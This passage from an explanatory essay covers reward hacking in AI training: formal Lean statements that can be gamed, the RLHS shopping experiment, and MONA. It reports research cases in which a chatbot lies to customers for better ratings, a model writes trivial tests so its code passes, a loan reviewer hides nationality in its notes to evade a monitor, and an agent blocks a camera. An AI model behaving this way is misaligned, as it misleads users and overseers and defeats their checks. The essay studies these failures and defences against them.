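A mistake that makes a formal statement false is fairly harmless, because no system can earn a reward for proving it, but one that makes the statement easier is more dangerous. If somebody accidentally restricted n to multiples of 4 in Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean would accept a proof of a case that Fermat had settled himself. When developers fix the statement in advance, the system can benefit from such a mistake only by luck. But if the system also translates problems into Lean, and the reward depends only on finding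 a proof, training will favour translations that are easy to prove.

Checking that a formal statement is right can take a lot of work, because its meaning depends on all the definitions it uses. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and considered the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because a random error in a definition would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. The proof is weaker evidence against errors that make the theorem easier to prove.

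The formal statement may also not be the paper's main result. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code checks only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, and Xena suspects that some of the formalisations were unfinished, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could still be misled.

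Checking a proof can also take a lot of memory. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's author ran out of memory while trying to compile it. It compiled on a machine that Anthropic then lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean itself has had a bug that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs. These problems show that developers who use Lean as a reward should spend most of their checking on the statements, since Lean checks the proofs. They don't show that a model has gamed Lean to earn reward.

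### Judgement after the consequences

Most tasks have no formal statement to prove, and the nearest available signal is how things turned out for the user. To get a simple version of this signal, the Qwen Team collected 125,528 work sessions between software engineers and a coding assistant, and had an AI judge label each of the engineers' replies as a positive, neutral or negative reaction to the assistant's last piece of work. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive, because satisfied users usually move on to the next request. Training on these labels improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one of them.

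The engineers reacted after seeing the work, so their replies are better grounded than opinions given beforehand. But replies in the same conversation often come too early to reflect faults that appear a month later. The team did not train a reward model on the reactions, because it expected a stronger assistant to exploit the reward model's errors.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, show how early feedback can do harm. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.) In their main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. The chatbot has all the product details, but the customer has to ask for them. The customer's true utility is

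- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

Suppose the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. If the chatbot falsely says that one does, the customer buys it, expects a utility near 1 and gives a high rating. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and is less pleased, so feedback at the end of the conversation rewards the lie. Once the customer learns the actual resolution, the customer's utility is −1 if the chatbot lied and 0 if it told the truth, so feedback given then rewards honesty.

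Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. After the simulated customer decides, a language model simulates the outcome, and the rating follows. The simulation does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by creating false hopes.

They tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated them before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

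| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row would not have shown any problem. On average, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. The hindsight version also did better on tests of truthfulness and privacy, although it had trained only on shopping.

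This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but the task was unusually simple, with a single decision and an outcome that anyone could check. Later ratings also couldn't reveal that the chatbot had talked someone out of a suitable product, because people who bought nothing received no new information. A simulator can also be wrong about the products. The chatbot would then have a reason to recommend a product that the simulator overrates, though no reason to lie about it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated processes will need more adaptive simulations.

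### Judgement before the consequences

When an agent acts in several steps, rewarding the outcome creates a further opening. The agent can use an early step to make a later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose closing it by never letting later rewards influence how training judges an earlier step. (MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".) Ordinary reinforcement learning judges a step by

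reward now + later rewards,

while MONA judges it by

reward now + an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be.

The overseer may think as far ahead as they like but must not use the observed results of the step.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being correct but not thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, the training reward was lower but the code was much better. The researchers repeated each version ten times.

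Suppose correct tests earn 1 and code that passes them earns another 1. The model's code passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time. The overseer estimates 0.5 for thorough tests and 0.1 for trivial ones.

| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Trivial tests | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |

MONA can work even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick. If the overseer gave both kinds of test the same estimate, MONA would favour neither, while ordinary training would still favour the trivial ones.

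MONA prevented hacking in two other settings. In one, a model that reviewed loan applications learned under ordinary training to hide the applicant's nationality in its notes so that it could use it later without alerting a monitor. In the other, an agent in a simple grid world learned under ordinary training to block a camera and then collect the same reward twice. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The proof covers only the incentives that training creates, so a model could still get a plan to do this from another source.

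MONA's protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the overseer's estimate. When the researchers let approval depend on outcomes, multi-step hacking could return. MONA also doesn't stop the agent from taking a single action that looks better than it is, such as giving a flattering answer. Letting the agent explain its action may make this problem worse, because the explanation can also mislead the overseer.

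MONA can also reduce performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated the move poorly, and MONA would have trained the program not to play it. Because of this loss of performance, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They intended it for much more capable systems, whose plans people might be unable to evaluate.

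| | RLHS | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the reward | Judgement after simulated consequences | Judgement before any consequences |
| Failure it prevents | Winning approval by raising false hopes | Using one step to make a later reward easier to get |
| Failure it permits | Steering people towards outcomes that the simulator or the later judge overrates | Misleading the overseer with a single action |

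The chatbot in the shopping experiment learned to lie because its raters had to predict consequences, and MONA's overseer has to predict them too. The hindsight method rewards consequences, which MONA rules out. The conflict between the two methods is smaller than it looks because the consequences in the shopping experiment were simulated, so the chatbot could not interfere with them after the conversation ended. If the reward depended on the bookkeeper's real verdict after a month, an agent that kept working for her would have that month to influence it. MONA's overseer could also borrow from the hindsight method by consulting a simulation that ignores the agent's own account of its plan. This would make a misleading account less useful without rewarding the agent for what actually happened, but errors in the simulation could mislead the overseer.
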